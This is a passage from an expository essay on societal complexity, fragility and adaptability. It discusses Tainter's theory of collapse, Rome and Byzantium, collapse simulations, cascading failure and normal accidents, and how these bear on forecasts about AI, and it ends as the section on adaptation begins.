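# Does growing societal complexity make humanity more fragile or more adaptable, and what does history imply for AI?

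## What societal complexity, fragility and adaptability mean

Societal complexity is the number of different parts, roles, rules and levels in a society, together with the density of the links between them. For most of the human past, people lived in bands or villages that governed themselves. *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (Carneiro, 1970) dates the first merging of villages into larger units to perhaps 5000 BC and the first state to around 4000 BC. Law, administration and trade have grown ever since, with interruptions. Humanity has survived, but nearly every state that took part in this growth has disappeared, including the Hittite kingdom, the western Roman Empire and the Soviet Union.

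Some scholars take this record as evidence that complex societies break, others as evidence that people keep finding ways to run them. Both views now appear in forecasts about whether people and institutions will cope with artificial intelligence (AI). The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. Writers use "complex", "fragile" and "collapse" to mean several different things, so a claim that is true under one meaning can be false under another.

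### What makes a society complex

Discussions of societal complexity usually start with the work of the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter. *Introducing Social and Cultural Complexity* (Tainter, 2006) defines complexity as a combination of differentiation and organisation. Differentiation is the variety of roles, institutions and things in a society. A hunter-gatherer society may contain a few dozen distinct social roles. Modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations, and an industrial society may contain more than a million kinds of social role. Organisation is the set of limits that some parts of a society place on what other parts do.

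Tainter's best illustration of the difference between complicated and complex is the American landing at Casablanca in 1942. The forces landed some 500,000 types of artefact, far more than the 3,000 to 6,000 "culture elements", from rituals to kinship categories, that anthropologists had listed among the native peoples of western North America. But the army had loaded its ships haphazardly. Guns reached the beach without gunsights, ammunition or gunners, important radio equipment was at the bottom of the hold because it was heavy enough to serve as ballast, and medical supplies stayed aboard for 36 critical hours. Tainter calls such a cargo complicated rather than complex, because no order of stowage governed where each item went.

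Constraint of this kind makes each part's behaviour simpler and more predictable, which is why specialists can rely on strangers. It can come from superiors or from equals. In a hierarchy, some parts rank above others, and orders travel quickly over a wide area. The member states of the European Union are in principle unranked and constrain one another through common policy. Tainter calls this arrangement a heterarchy. It draws on more kinds of experience than a hierarchy but takes longer to act.

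Having many parts does not necessarily make a system complex. Describing every atom in a cubic centimetre of water would take more than ten billion times as many books as the Library of Congress holds, according to NECSI's *Complexity Rising*, yet a cup of water left alone behaves very simply because its atoms move more or less independently. Likewise, a large society can be less complex than a small one. Some chiefdoms in western South America had more than 100,000 members, according to Palomar College's *Chiefdoms and States*, but a city-state with a tenth of that population would be more complex if it had courts, guilds and tax offices that the chiefdom lacked.

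Technical sophistication is also different from complexity. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a jet engine, which is intricate, but which an engineer can largely understand from its components and the predictable relations between them. A complex system also has emergent behaviour, which nobody could predict from the parts alone. Difficulty isn't a sign of complexity either. A badly drafted tax form is hard to follow, but it adds no roles or links to the society that uses it.

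Not everyone finds Tainter's definition clear. A reply on the mailing list where he had posted it, *Joseph Tainter's Social and Cultural Complexity*, objected that counting elements reveals nothing about complexity, a point Tainter had largely made himself. It also objected that a muddled cargo is in one sense more complex, since assembling a weapon from it takes more steps. The anonymous reviewer of his 1988 book in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* found that he uses the word "complexity" loosely enough to include sheer size. The cargo objection mostly changes the subject from whether the parts work together to how long a procedure is. The complaint about size matters more in practice, because large societies usually have more roles and levels too, and Seshat, a databank of past societies, includes population and territory among its measures of complexity.

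Tainter argues that societies become more complex to solve problems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the United States government formed new bureaus, rearranged old ones and tightened its control of behaviour. Each addition takes energy, labour, money or time. The marginal return on complexity is the extra benefit a society gets from one more unit of organisation, rules or specialisation, and the decline of that return is central to Tainter's theory of collapse. But Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, holds that complexity has on balance made people better off, and cites the rise in lifespans over the past two centuries.

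### Collapse, fragility, resilience and adaptability

Tainter (1988) defined collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", as quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*. A milder or slower loss counts only as weakness and decline, according to Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on ‘Collapse’* (2021). In Roman's *Theories and Models* (2023), the signs of collapse include the disappearance or steep decline of social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, monumental building, trade, the flow of information, and the extent of territory under one political unit.

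On this definition a society can collapse while most of its people live on. It can also change rulers without collapsing. When a conqueror takes a kingdom and keeps its courts and tax collectors, the kingdom ends but the society loses very little complexity, so a table of how long states survived may include endings that were not collapses. Collapse is not always a misfortune. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer reports Tainter's view that it sometimes leaves smaller units, whose size makes them better able to look after themselves. Arnscheidt and colleagues set a much harsher test for *global* collapse, based on food and shelter rather than organisation. The world system must slide rapidly towards a state in which it can no longer provide for the material subsistence of most humans.

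Fragility is the tendency to suffer disproportionate damage from a shock. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, make "disproportionate" exact. Formally, they measure how fast the expected shortfall below some chosen threshold grows as the downward spread of outcomes widens. The same property shows up in a simpler inequality. Let *z* be the size of a shock and Π(*z*) its effect on an object, which they write as a negative number because it is a loss. Then, for any *n* greater than 1 and up to the point where the object breaks,

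Π(*nz*) < *n* · Π(*z*)

One shock *n* times as large does more harm than *n* separate shocks of the original size. A coffee cup survives thousands of small knocks on the table but breaks in one fall to the floor. Taleb and Douady point out that most things that have lasted must respond to shocks this way. If a one-millimetre jump did a proportional share of the damage of a thirty-foot fall, a person would die within hours from pacing the living room. A long record of surviving small shocks is therefore weak evidence of surviving a large one.

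How easily something breaks is separate from how easily it can be restored. *Big is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016), a study of why large capital projects go wrong, plots the two on different axes. An egg breaks easily and stays broken. A multi-use fuse also breaks easily, by design, but can be reset. A diamond seldom breaks, but the damage is permanent. Fungi resist breaking and recover well.

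Two hypothetical electricity grids show how fragility differs from frequent failure. The first fails only once in forty years, but its power stations all need outside current to start, so nobody can restart it after a full blackout. The second fails for ten minutes every month, which adds up to 480 failures and eighty hours of downtime over the same forty years. The first grid has by far the better record until it fails, but it is the fragile one because it cannot recover. The second has resilience, the ability to absorb a shock or recover from it while keeping the main functions.

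Adaptability, which goes beyond resilience, is the ability to change structure or rules to meet new problems. Suppose the second grid keeps failing because summers have become hotter. Engineers who restore the old design each time have a resilient grid, but they have not adapted it. Adapting it would mean dividing the network into sections that can run alone, or changing the tariff to reduce demand on hot evenings.

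Researchers define these terms in different ways. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, define resilience as the capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. They define adaptability more narrowly, as the capacity of the people in a system to manage its resilience, and use "transformability" for the capacity to create a fundamentally new system when the old one has become untenable. The debate over history and AI involves both capacities, and the broad sense of adaptability covers them. Tainter (2006) uses "resiliency" for a system's ability to adjust its configuration and function under disturbance, which is close to adaptability, and warns that a society may have to abandon things it values to do so. Tainter (2014), in *Complexity,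 problem-solving, sustainability and resilience*, moves closer to the sense of recovery. He adds that a society needs problem-solving capacity in reserve before a major challenge arrives, which matters for both senses.

### One institution, one polity, or humanity

We can't say whether a system will cope until we specify which system we mean. The smallest candidate is a single institution, such as a court, ministry or firm. The next is the polity, an independently governed political unit such as a chiefdom, city-state, kingdom or empire. The largest is humanity as a whole.

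The end of an institution can be an adaptation for the larger system it belongs to. Walker and colleagues describe how decades of cattle ranching in southeastern Zimbabwe had degraded the rangeland, while the terms of trade had declined. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, many separate ranches gave way to a few wildlife conservancies, where the owners removed livestock and fences and managed the land together for tourism and hunting. The cattle ranch had failed as an institution, but the land went on supporting people. A paper in *Community Resilience to Climate Change* states the general rule that transformation at smaller scales enables resilience at larger ones. Larger scales also affect smaller ones, and Walker and colleagues again cite Zimbabwe, where an autocratic regime set back local successes.

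Between polities and humanity the answer depends on the links. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, gives the formula for a system that needs every one of its parts. If part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the whole fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

In a hypothetical group of ten polities, each has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing from its own troubles in a given century. If every polity needs the other nine, one collapse brings down all ten, so the chance of collapse rises to about 65 per cent for each polity and for the whole group. If each can survive without the others, its chance of collapse stays at 10 per cent, and the chance that all ten collapse is one in ten billion.

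Links can also protect the parts they join. Arnscheidt and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Engineers and risk scholars call a system tightly coupled when its links pass a failure on before anyone can intervene. Manheim gives the example of farming, where the family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour when one of them failed. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers, which its neighbours may lose on the same day.

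### The argument from history

Applied to AI, the hopeful reading of the record comes down to a short argument.

1. Societal complexity has risen for millennia.
2. Humanity has coped with the rise.
3. AI brings more complexity.
4. So humanity will probably cope with AI.

The conclusion follows only if the next increase in complexity resembles the earlier ones in whatever made coping possible. A simpler version of the argument looks only at duration. Roman describes the reasoning of the astrophysicist J. R. Gott, who held that an observer who arrives at a random moment in a thing's life has a 95 per cent chance of being outside its first and last 2.5 per cent. For a species about 200,000 years old, that gives a future of between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. The range is too wide to be very useful, and Roman doubts that the present is a random moment, given how fast population and technology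 have changed. The four-line argument is more ambitious because it relies on what people did when complexity rose.

The weakest word in premise 2 is "coped". The premise is plainly true if coping means that the species survived, but it has many historical exceptions if coping means that polities kept their complexity.

Those who see complexity as a source of fragility accept premises 1 and 3. They accept premise 2 for the species but not for individual polities, and they deny that humanity's survival so far shows it would survive in a more tightly linked world. They can even use premise 3 to argue for fragility. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to suggest that, if AI makes the whole world a tightly coupled complex system, catastrophic failures should be expected by default. Those who see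 complexity as a means of adaptation accept all three premises and interpret the second as causal, holding that humanity coped because it added roles, rules and organisation.

People who regard AI as a break with the past can accept premises 1 and 2. They deny premise 3 in the sense the argument needs, because they see AI as a different kind of change, not just a further increase in complexity. People who expect institutions to absorb AI accept premise 3 in that sense, along with the conclusion. They depend less on the first two premises than anyone else, since the record of earlier industrial-age technologies would support their conclusion nearly as well as six thousand years of states.

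## The case that growing complexity makes societies fragile

A society can become fragile by using so many of its resources to maintain itself that it has little left for emergencies. It can also become fragile because its parts depend on one another so closely that one failure stops the rest. Tainter's theory, from his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, is about the first problem. Most work on the second comes from people who study accidents, ecosystems and global catastrophes. A society may have both problems at once, but the evidence and the objections differ for each.

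### Falling returns and shrinking reserves

Tainter's argument starts from the premise that a complex society needs more energy per person than a simple one. In *Fragile, impermanent things*, an interview with McKenzie (2025) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he compares this to a deer needing more calories than a nematode worm. Fossil fuels now hide this need, but before people burned them, greater complexity meant harder work. In 2022, Tainter told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast *The Great Simplification*, that about 90 per cent of the population produced food before fossil fuels. That left roughly a tenth of the people and of the energy for government, learning and every other specialised activity.

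Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, argues that societies usually become more complex because they have problems to solve, and that solving them forces people to find more resources. He calls the common explanation substantially incorrect, which is that innovations produced surplus energy and people chose to use it for a more elaborate way of life. On his account, a society can't protect itself just by consuming less, because solving the next problem will take whatever it has saved.

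Suppose raiders threaten a border province. The ruler posts a garrison there and sets up an office to collect the tax that pays for it. Early measures like these tend to achieve a lot for the money because people try the cheap, easy solutions first. Later ones achieve less, and the ruler still has to feed the garrison after the raiders have gone. Tainter described the process to Hagens as seductive, because each addition seems small and affordable and people don't look at the cumulative cost.

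He saw a modern version while working for the United States Forest Service. As citizens' groups got better at contesting the agency's decisions, the agency got better at defending them, and the costs of both kept rising. In an interview with Kazys Varnelis for *Volume* magazine during the late-2000s financial crisis, he said people in the agency called this "analysis paralysis".

An invented function shows how such growth uses up reserves. Let C be the amount of complexity in arbitrary units. Suppose it brings a benefit of 100 · ln(1 + C) and costs 10C to maintain. What remains is the surplus that the society can use in an emergency:

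surplus = 100 · ln(1 + C) − 10C

One more unit of complexity adds about 100/(1 + C) to the benefit and 10 to the upkeep. These amounts are equal when C is 9, where the surplus peaks at about 140. When C is 20, the total benefit has risen from 230 to 304, but upkeep has risen from 90 to 200, so the surplus is only about 104. A society that could survive a shock requiring 120 to deal with when C was 9 could no longer do so when C was 20. Yet most observers would think the society was stronger at 20, because it would have more officials, more soldiers and a larger total output.

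According to the Astral Codex Ten reviewer, a state past the critical point responds to the next stress by adding another stage of complexity, which makes matters worse because it demands more than the state's people can bear. In the example, five more units would cut the surplus from 104 to about 76.

The function leaves out why a society goes past 9. In Tainter's account, problems keep arriving, and each addition of complexity prevents a loss. A ruler who refuses to pay for the garrison saves the money but loses the province. The function is also milder than the theory in one respect, because a logarithm never falls, whereas on Tainter's curve the total benefit eventually declines while costs keep rising.

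Tainter wrote in 1988 that once marginal returns are falling, "collapse becomes a mathematical likelihood, requiring little more than sufficient passage of time". For example, if a society stays at C = 20 and each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a shock larger than its surplus, the chance of at least one such shock within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. This assumes that the society goes the whole century without cutting its costs or finding new resources. Tainter was less categorical when he spoke to Varnelis. He thought diminishing returns were probably inevitable, but said that collapse need not follow and that collapses are "not that common".

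### Rome and Byzantium

Tainter has worked most on the case of Rome. In the third century AD the empire faced one challenge after another, and its rulers responded by enlarging the government and building a larger, more elaborate army. Peasant farmers paid for both through higher taxes. The empire gained no new provinces or comforts from the added expense. Tainter told McKenzie that the cost of being the Roman Empire kept rising simply to maintain the status quo. The empire survived a crisis of about fifty years by becoming still more complex and costly. When Germanic peoples later invaded, the western empire could no longer defend itself, and it disintegrated.

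Tainter argues that each time the Roman Empire successfully adapted, it was left with less in reserve. In the third century it changed its structure to meet new problems, and a historian writing in AD 300 could have presented this as a triumph of adaptability. Tainter would not dispute that the changes worked at the time. He thinks most emperors acted rationally, and he rejects elite mismanagement as the underlying cause of the collapse.

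The best-known evidence is the fall in the silver content of the denarius, the standard Roman coin, from the first century to the third. Tainter takes this as a sign that the government could no longer cover the rising cost of its court and bureaucracy. But Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, point to another possible cause, the depletion of the gold and silver mines in Spain, which Tainter's 1988 book never mentions. Roman mining and industry collapsed at about the time of the third-century crisis. Bardi and colleagues accept that this doesn't prove the mines were exhausted, though they think it shows a real shortage of precious metal. Either a silver shortage or an oversized bureaucracy would lead a government to debase its coinage, so the debasement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

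Tainter's theory is one of many explanations for the fall of Rome. Bardi and colleagues cite a 1984 count of about 210. The historian J. B. Bury attributed the fall to several unrelated events that happened to coincide, which Tainter paraphrased as "just bad luck". Tainter's theory has the advantage of covering many collapses, and the Roman record is consistent with it but doesn't favor it over the alternatives.

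The Byzantine Empire, the eastern half of the Roman Empire, is the one case Tainter knows of a complex society that survived by simplifying. In the seventh century Arab armies conquered the Near East as far as modern Turkey, and later North Africa, and the empire lost about half its revenue. It cut back its professional army and settled soldiers on the land as a peasant militia. Tainter told McKenzie that only Constantinople and Thessalonica survived as cities and that literature almost vanished. People from the other cities scattered to farm or moved to fortified hilltops.

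Hagens had interpreted the Byzantine simplification as a planned soft landing. Tainter corrected him, saying that the Byzantines simplified only because "their backs were to the wall". He also insists that the simplification was a collapse, and by his definition it was. But the Byzantine state then lasted until 1453. If a polity can collapse and go on for eight centuries, collapse in Tainter's sense may be how a society recovers its resilience. Tainter concludes, more gloomily, that no society will simplify by choice for long, because some new problem will force it to become complex again.

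One example and the absence of others are thin evidence for that claim. Smaller retreats from complexity are common, as Tainter conceded when Hagens asked whether a society can solve problems without using more energy. Legislatures often decline to tackle a problem, or pay for one programme by cutting another. None of these retreats simplifies a whole society, but enough of them could keep a society from becoming much more complex than is best for it.

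### What the models of collapse assume

Because historical collapses can't be repeated as experiments, several researchers have built simulations of the theory. Bardi and colleagues model a society as a chain of four stocks. Natural resources feed the economy, the economy feeds a "bureaucracy" that includes the army, court, nobility and priests, and everything ends as pollution. The size of each flow depends on the stocks it connects. Bureaucracy increases production a little, multiplying it by one plus its size, but it also drains the economy. In the main run, resources start at 1 unit, the economy at 0.1 and the bureaucracy at 0.01, and the resources do not renew.

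In Bardi and colleagues' model, the economy and the bureaucracy grow, peak and shrink to nothing, usually declining faster than they grew. As the bureaucracy grows, production rises at first and then turns down, much as in Tainter's curve of diminishing returns to complexity. During the decline, production is lower than it was when the bureaucracy was the same size during growth, so halving the bureaucracy doesn't bring back the earlier production. If real societies behave this way, cutting a declining society's administration may not revive it.

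But the collapse comes from the assumption about resources. An economy that lives entirely on a stock it can't renew must end, whatever its officials do. A simpler version of the model, with only resources and an economy and no separate bureaucracy, yields a curve even more like Tainter's. If the resources in that version regrow like a biological population, the model oscillates without end. Bardi and colleagues also find the same bend in the records of American whaling between 1820 and 1880, using the fleet's tonnage for complexity and sperm oil for benefits. The whalers were running out of whales, so a curve that fits them as well as it fits Rome doesn't help us decide whether Rome ran short of silver or had too many officials.

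Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, leave resource depletion out and concentrate on administration. Their society has 400 members, whom random links connect. At first all are labourers. Anyone with a link to an administrator becomes a "coordinated" labourer and works more efficiently. The total energy produced is

E = R(N_L + N_C^φ)

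Here N_L is the number of uncoordinated labourers, N_C the number of coordinated ones, and φ the strength of the gain from coordination. R is the resources available at each step, usually close to 1 but occasionally much lower to represent a shock. With φ at 1.05, as in their example, 300 coordinated labourers produce about as much as 399 uncoordinated ones.

In the model, whenever energy per head falls below a fixed requirement, the society promotes its best-connected coordinated labourer to administrator. Administrators produce nothing, and in the basic version they never go back to labouring. The first few appointments raise output because each brings many labourers under coordination. Later ones reach almost nobody new and still remove a labourer, so output falls. The society then appoints more administrators, until all 400 people are administrators and production is zero.

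Schunck and colleagues find two ways for a society to avoid collapse. Administrators can become more effective (a higher φ), or people can move at random into and out of administration. Random movement works if on average at least one person changes role per time step. In a run with about eight changes per step, the society survived, but slightly more than half its members ended up in administration, and it kept producing only about half the energy it required.

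Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model can add administrators in response to a shock but cannot remove them. They defend this with Tainter's own observation that societies seldom reduce their complexity deliberately, so the simulation assumes the most disputed claim in the theory. They also discuss an earlier model by Guzmán and colleagues (2018), in which a warrior class can't outgrow the food supply and the danger of collapse fades once societies become complex. The two models disagree largely because only the earlier one ties the size of the elite to available energy.

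Simulations like these show that Tainter's argument is coherent and that a spiral can start from decisions that each look sensible. They are weak evidence that any real society fell this way, because rival mechanisms produce the same decline. To tell these mechanisms apart, a historian would need evidence such as administrative costs per head rising and their benefits falling while mines and harvests were still productive. The Roman data in Bardi and colleagues can't settle this, because army size represents complexity and revenue in silver coin represents its benefits, and that revenue would also fall if the silver ran out.

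### New energy, new ideas and the problem of measurement

The strongest reason to doubt that falling returns end in collapse is that the benefit curve can shift upward. Suppose a new energy source doubles the benefit in the earlier example to 200 · ln(1 + C) and leaves costs unchanged. The society at C = 20 now has a surplus of about 409 instead of 104, and it is almost exactly at the complexity that maximizes its surplus. A shock of 120 becomes fatal at a complexity of about 74, up from about 17.

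Tainter accepts this and uses it to explain why industrial societies have survived. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996), he argues that problem-solving systems eventually need growing subsidies of energy or they collapse. Fossil fuels have provided that subsidy, but he doubts whether another will always arrive in time.

Tainter gives two reasons. Energy is becoming harder to get. In 1940 American oil and gas producers obtained about 100 units of energy for each unit they used, he told Hagens, and by 2022 they obtained about 15. Invention is also becoming harder. With the economists Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo, Tainter analysed more than three million American patents granted since the early 1970s and found that each patent takes more and more inventors. Patents per inventor fell by over 20 per cent in about thirty years, he told Munson in an interview in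 *Understanding Growth*.

Both trends support the premise that returns diminish, but neither is as alarming as it sounds. At an energy return of 100 to 1, producers use 1 per cent of the energy to obtain more. At 15 to 1 they use just under 7 per cent, which still leaves 93 per cent for the rest of society. The losses become severe only at much lower ratios, such as 3 to 1, where producers use a third of the energy. A 20 per cent fall in patents per inventor leaves the total unchanged if the number of inventors rises by a quarter. Patents also differ enormously in value, so counting them can't show whether important discoveries have become rarer.

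The oil price rise of 2008 shows how hard it is to turn the theory into a forecast. With oil at 140 dollars a barrel, Tainter feared that the end might be coming. He did not foresee fracking, the technique that opened up oil and gas in shale rock. He told Hagens he strongly suspects that industrial societies would have collapsed without it. An optimist can reply that high prices lead people to develop new sources. Tainter answers that fracking gave these societies a few more decades, and that relying on another such breakthrough is "a faith-based approach to the future".

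This exchange points to a deeper weakness, which is that the theory fits any outcome unless someone can measure the returns on complexity beforehand. A collapse can always be attributed to low returns, and survival to something that raised them. Few such measurements exist. Bardi and colleagues note that Tainter's thesis does not rest directly on quantitative data, and Schunck and colleagues call the evidence on how complexity changes over time scarce. The signs of collapse listed by Roman are themselves losses of complexity, so a researcher who explains a collapse by the society's complexity may only be restating that it collapsed.

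Even for a crisis as recent and well documented as the financial crash, it is unclear whether the system was too complex or not complex enough. Varnelis suggested that the crash had purged the system of "toxic complexity", since hardly anyone understood the new products. Tainter disagreed, arguing that the system was not complex *enough* because banks had invented new instruments but governments had not added the regulation to constrain them. By his definition, complexity requires organisation as well as variety. He made the same point about traffic at New York's Holland Tunnel, which flowed better after someone added a stoplight. If a crash can result from too little complexity as well as too much, a rise in complexity is not by itself a warning sign. The burdens and benefits of the particular addition matter, and those are much harder to judge from history.

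### Tainter on the present

Readers often want Tainter to say whether collapse is near, but he has mostly declined. Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026) credits him with professional integrity for this. His evidence covers ancient societies over long periods, so a few years of news can't confirm or refute his theory.

McKenzie asked him about familiar symptoms, including inflation, resentment of taxes and young adults who feel worse off than their parents. He replied that his own generation had made the same complaint at that age. "I don't see any of that as leading to a collapse," he said. He called Covid-19 a minor crisis by historical standards and said that humans muddle through. In *Why Complex Societies Collapse*, Rachel Donald reports with some surprise that he sees nothing special about the present world.

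But he told Hagens that, while writing the book, he realised the theory applied "to us today and to our future very explicitly". His fears in 2008 were real, but he refuses to diagnose a collapse from public discontent or put a date on one. Asked about climate change, he was fairly sure that societies have the means to cope, and doubted only whether they can bear the cost.

Tainter does think the present differs from antiquity in one respect. Ancient societies could collapse alone, but no society today is isolated. When a state such as Syria begins to disintegrate, outside powers step in and may try to set up a functioning government and economy. Tainter cannot imagine western Europe collapsing while the rest of the world does nothing. He infers that a modern collapse would have to be total, and that billions of people would die.

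### Cascading failure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that some future invention might by default destroy any civilisation that discovers it. Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse without such an invention. In his fragile world hypothesis, harmless and useful technologies accumulate, each relying on others, until a shock large enough to bring down the whole system becomes almost certain. He offers this as a hypothesis and thinks the danger is probably not yet critical.

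He says the argument fails if any of its three assumptions is false. The first is that in at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport, new technology will keep trading resilience for efficiency. The second is that economic growth won't make resources so abundant that everyone can easily afford to be robust. The third is that weaknesses will remain hard to find, so at least some failures will come as a surprise.

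Fragile systems still need not bring down a civilisation. For that, Manheim adds three preconditions:

- People depend on complex systems that they can't replace with simpler ones.
- Failures are rare enough for people to build far beyond what they can maintain or replace before one occurs.
- Failures either spread from system to system or have a common cause.

The first is easy to see in farming, where owners scrap old machinery and the workers who knew the old methods retire. The second is less obvious because reliability is part of the problem. A system that often fails stays simple because people keep having to repair it. If moderate spending on safety makes failures rarer without eliminating them, people keep adding dependencies between failures. By the time something breaks, they may be four or five steps past the last version they could safely return to.

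The third precondition can be put into numbers. Take a system with 100 parts, all of them necessary, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. By the formula for necessary parts,

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing in that year, although every part is 99 per cent reliable. Now give each part an independent backup that is just as reliable. A function is lost only if the part and its backup both fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that the whole system fails drops to about 1 per cent.

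But suppose that each part and its backup rely on the same supplier, and that each of these 100 suppliers has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing. The chance of losing any one function is then about 0.51 per cent, nearly all of it from the supplier, and the chance of losing the whole system rises to about 40 per cent. The owner has paid for a hundred backups, but the shared suppliers remove most of their value, and this dependency may not appear in any contract.

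Concentration can make failures rarer but harder to recover from. If a single supplier served all 200 components, the chance of failure would be only about 1.5 per cent, because only one supplier could fail instead of a hundred. A manager might well prefer that arrangement. But if that supplier did fail, all hundred functions would stop together, leaving no working part of the system to help restore the others.

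Car makers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Manheim cites later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12 to 13 per cent of a firm's direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back. A shared method can also expose many firms to the same failure. The security flaw known as Spectre affected processors from competing manufacturers because all of them used the same technique to speed up calculations.

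Firms have too little reason to remove such risks. The most a company can lose is its own existence, however much damage its failure does to others, so it will rationally spend less on safety than society would want. Manheim expects resilience to be undersupplied because, like clean air, it is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

His conclusion is harder to assess than these steps. Over unlimited time, any yearly risk that stays above some fixed level, however small, becomes a near certainty. Manheim doesn't estimate how fast the risk grows, and an estimate would make the hypothesis much more informative. The formula also treats every part as indispensable, though many have substitutes. For example, a car maker without one pigment can sell cars in another colour.

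### Random systems and normal accidents

A well-known result from ecology appears to show that large, dense systems are unstable even when no part is indispensable. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972), the ecologist Robert May considered a system of S parts in which any two interact with probability C, a letter that here stands for the density of links. Each part, on its own, returns to its resting level at a rate of 1. The effects of the parts on one another are random, with an average of zero and a typical strength of σ. May found that a large system of this kind is almost certain to be stable if

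σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if the figure is above 1.

The reason is that each part receives influences from about SC others. Some push it up and others push it down, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number. The system is stable as long as this combined push is weaker than each part's own tendency to settle. In a system of 100 parts, with a tenth of the possible links present and an average link strength of 0.3, the combined push is about 0.95 times the tendency to settle, so small disturbances die away. Adding 25 more parts of the same kind, without changing the original ones, raises the ratio to 1.06, and small disturbances grow.

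May's result contradicted the assumption that more complex ecosystems are more stable. It applies poorly to societies, because people don't connect things at random. In a market, a shortage raises the price, and the higher price draws in more supply. When influences tend to oppose each other in this way, a system can be larger and denser before it becomes unstable. Dividing a system into separate groups also makes it more stable. If the 125 parts form five separate groups of 25, with the same density of links inside each group, the figure falls to 0.47. In the simulations of Schunck and colleagues, a few societies survived indefinitely because their networks had split by chance into disconnected pieces. An unstable equilibrium also need not lead to catastrophe, since a disturbance may move the system to a different but tolerable state.

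In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used real accidents to examine why disasters happen in plants that have many safety devices and trained operators. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. Each fault was manageable alone, but together they produced a situation that nobody in the control room understood in time.

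Perrow concluded that such accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee or observe, and are so tightly coupled that there is no time to work out what is happening. He called the accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's design, though they may be very rare. A university also has many unforeseen interactions, but its departments are loosely coupled, so a problem in one seldom stops another. Adding safety devices may not prevent these accidents, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Systems with both properties are also hard to manage, because tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, while unforeseen interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise.

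Perrow's categories, like Tainter's theory, are hard to apply before the event. It is easy to call a system tightly coupled just because it has had an accident. Commercial aviation is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Perrow's theory, since it has become more complex since 1984 and also much safer per flight. Airlines learn from frequent small failures. Perrow's account is most persuasive where organisations can't do this because the failures that matter are rare and huge.

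Civilisation as a whole has that problem, because we can't practise on smaller copies of it. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from the global system itself, which produces both hazards and the vulnerabilities that make them deadly. A new virus, for example, is more dangerous when aircraft can carry it between continents in a day and hospitals have saved money by keeping few spare beds. Assessing pandemics, transport and hospital budgets separately misses the risk they create together.

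### Can people design the fragility out?

Engineers can reply that they know how to build in redundancy. In computer networks, for example, individual machines break all the time, but the networks keep running because their designers expected breakdowns and provided other routes and copies of the data. Manheim accepts that modern networks are not fragile in the way his simple model implies. The drop from 63 per cent to 1 per cent in the worked example shows how much independent backups can help.

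He doubts that the solution generalises. Designers protect a system against the faults they expect, then trim that protection to the cheapest level that meets the target, which leaves the system exposed to faults nobody thought of. In an ecosystem, several species often do the same job, so a disease that kills one spares the others. Engineers more often install two identical units, which share any design flaw. Software developers remove duplicate code because a single version is easier to maintain, but any error in that version then affects every program that uses it.

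Still, people can change these habits and incentives. A regulator can require hospitals or banks to name their suppliers' suppliers and to show that their backups don't rely on the same ones. A government can pay for spare capacity that no single firm would buy. The argument from cascading failure is a strong warning that growing societies become fragile by default, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that fragility is inevitable.

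However, redundancy itself adds complexity, which connects Tainter's theory to Manheim's. A backup for each of 100 parts means 100 more parts to maintain, plus inspectors to check that the backups are independent. The society has to support all of this out of its surplus. Spare capacity looks like waste in quiet years, so a government short of money is likely to cut it early. A society far along Tainter's curve could therefore know how to prevent a cascade but lack the resources to do it.

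## The case that complexity is how societies adapt

People who see complexity as a means of adaptation agree with Tainter that it is a way of solving problems, but add that a society can keep its solutions. A province that has organised a grain store, a land register or a merchants' court can use it again in the next drought or dispute. On this view, the specialists and records that Tainter counts as upkeep also preserve solutions, and a society with many of these can survive shocks that would ruin a simpler one.

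Insurance is the easiest case to quantify. Suppose each of 100 villages has a 5 per cent chance of losing its harvest in any year. A village that stores a tenth of a normal harvest still goes hungry when its crop fails. If all 100 put their tenths into a common store, the store can replace ten lost harvests, and the chance that more than ten harvests fail in the same year is about 1 per cent. The scheme needs clerks to record the deposits, carts to move the grain and judges to settle disputes about who lost a crop. It also depends on harvests failing independently, because one drought across the whole district would empty the store.

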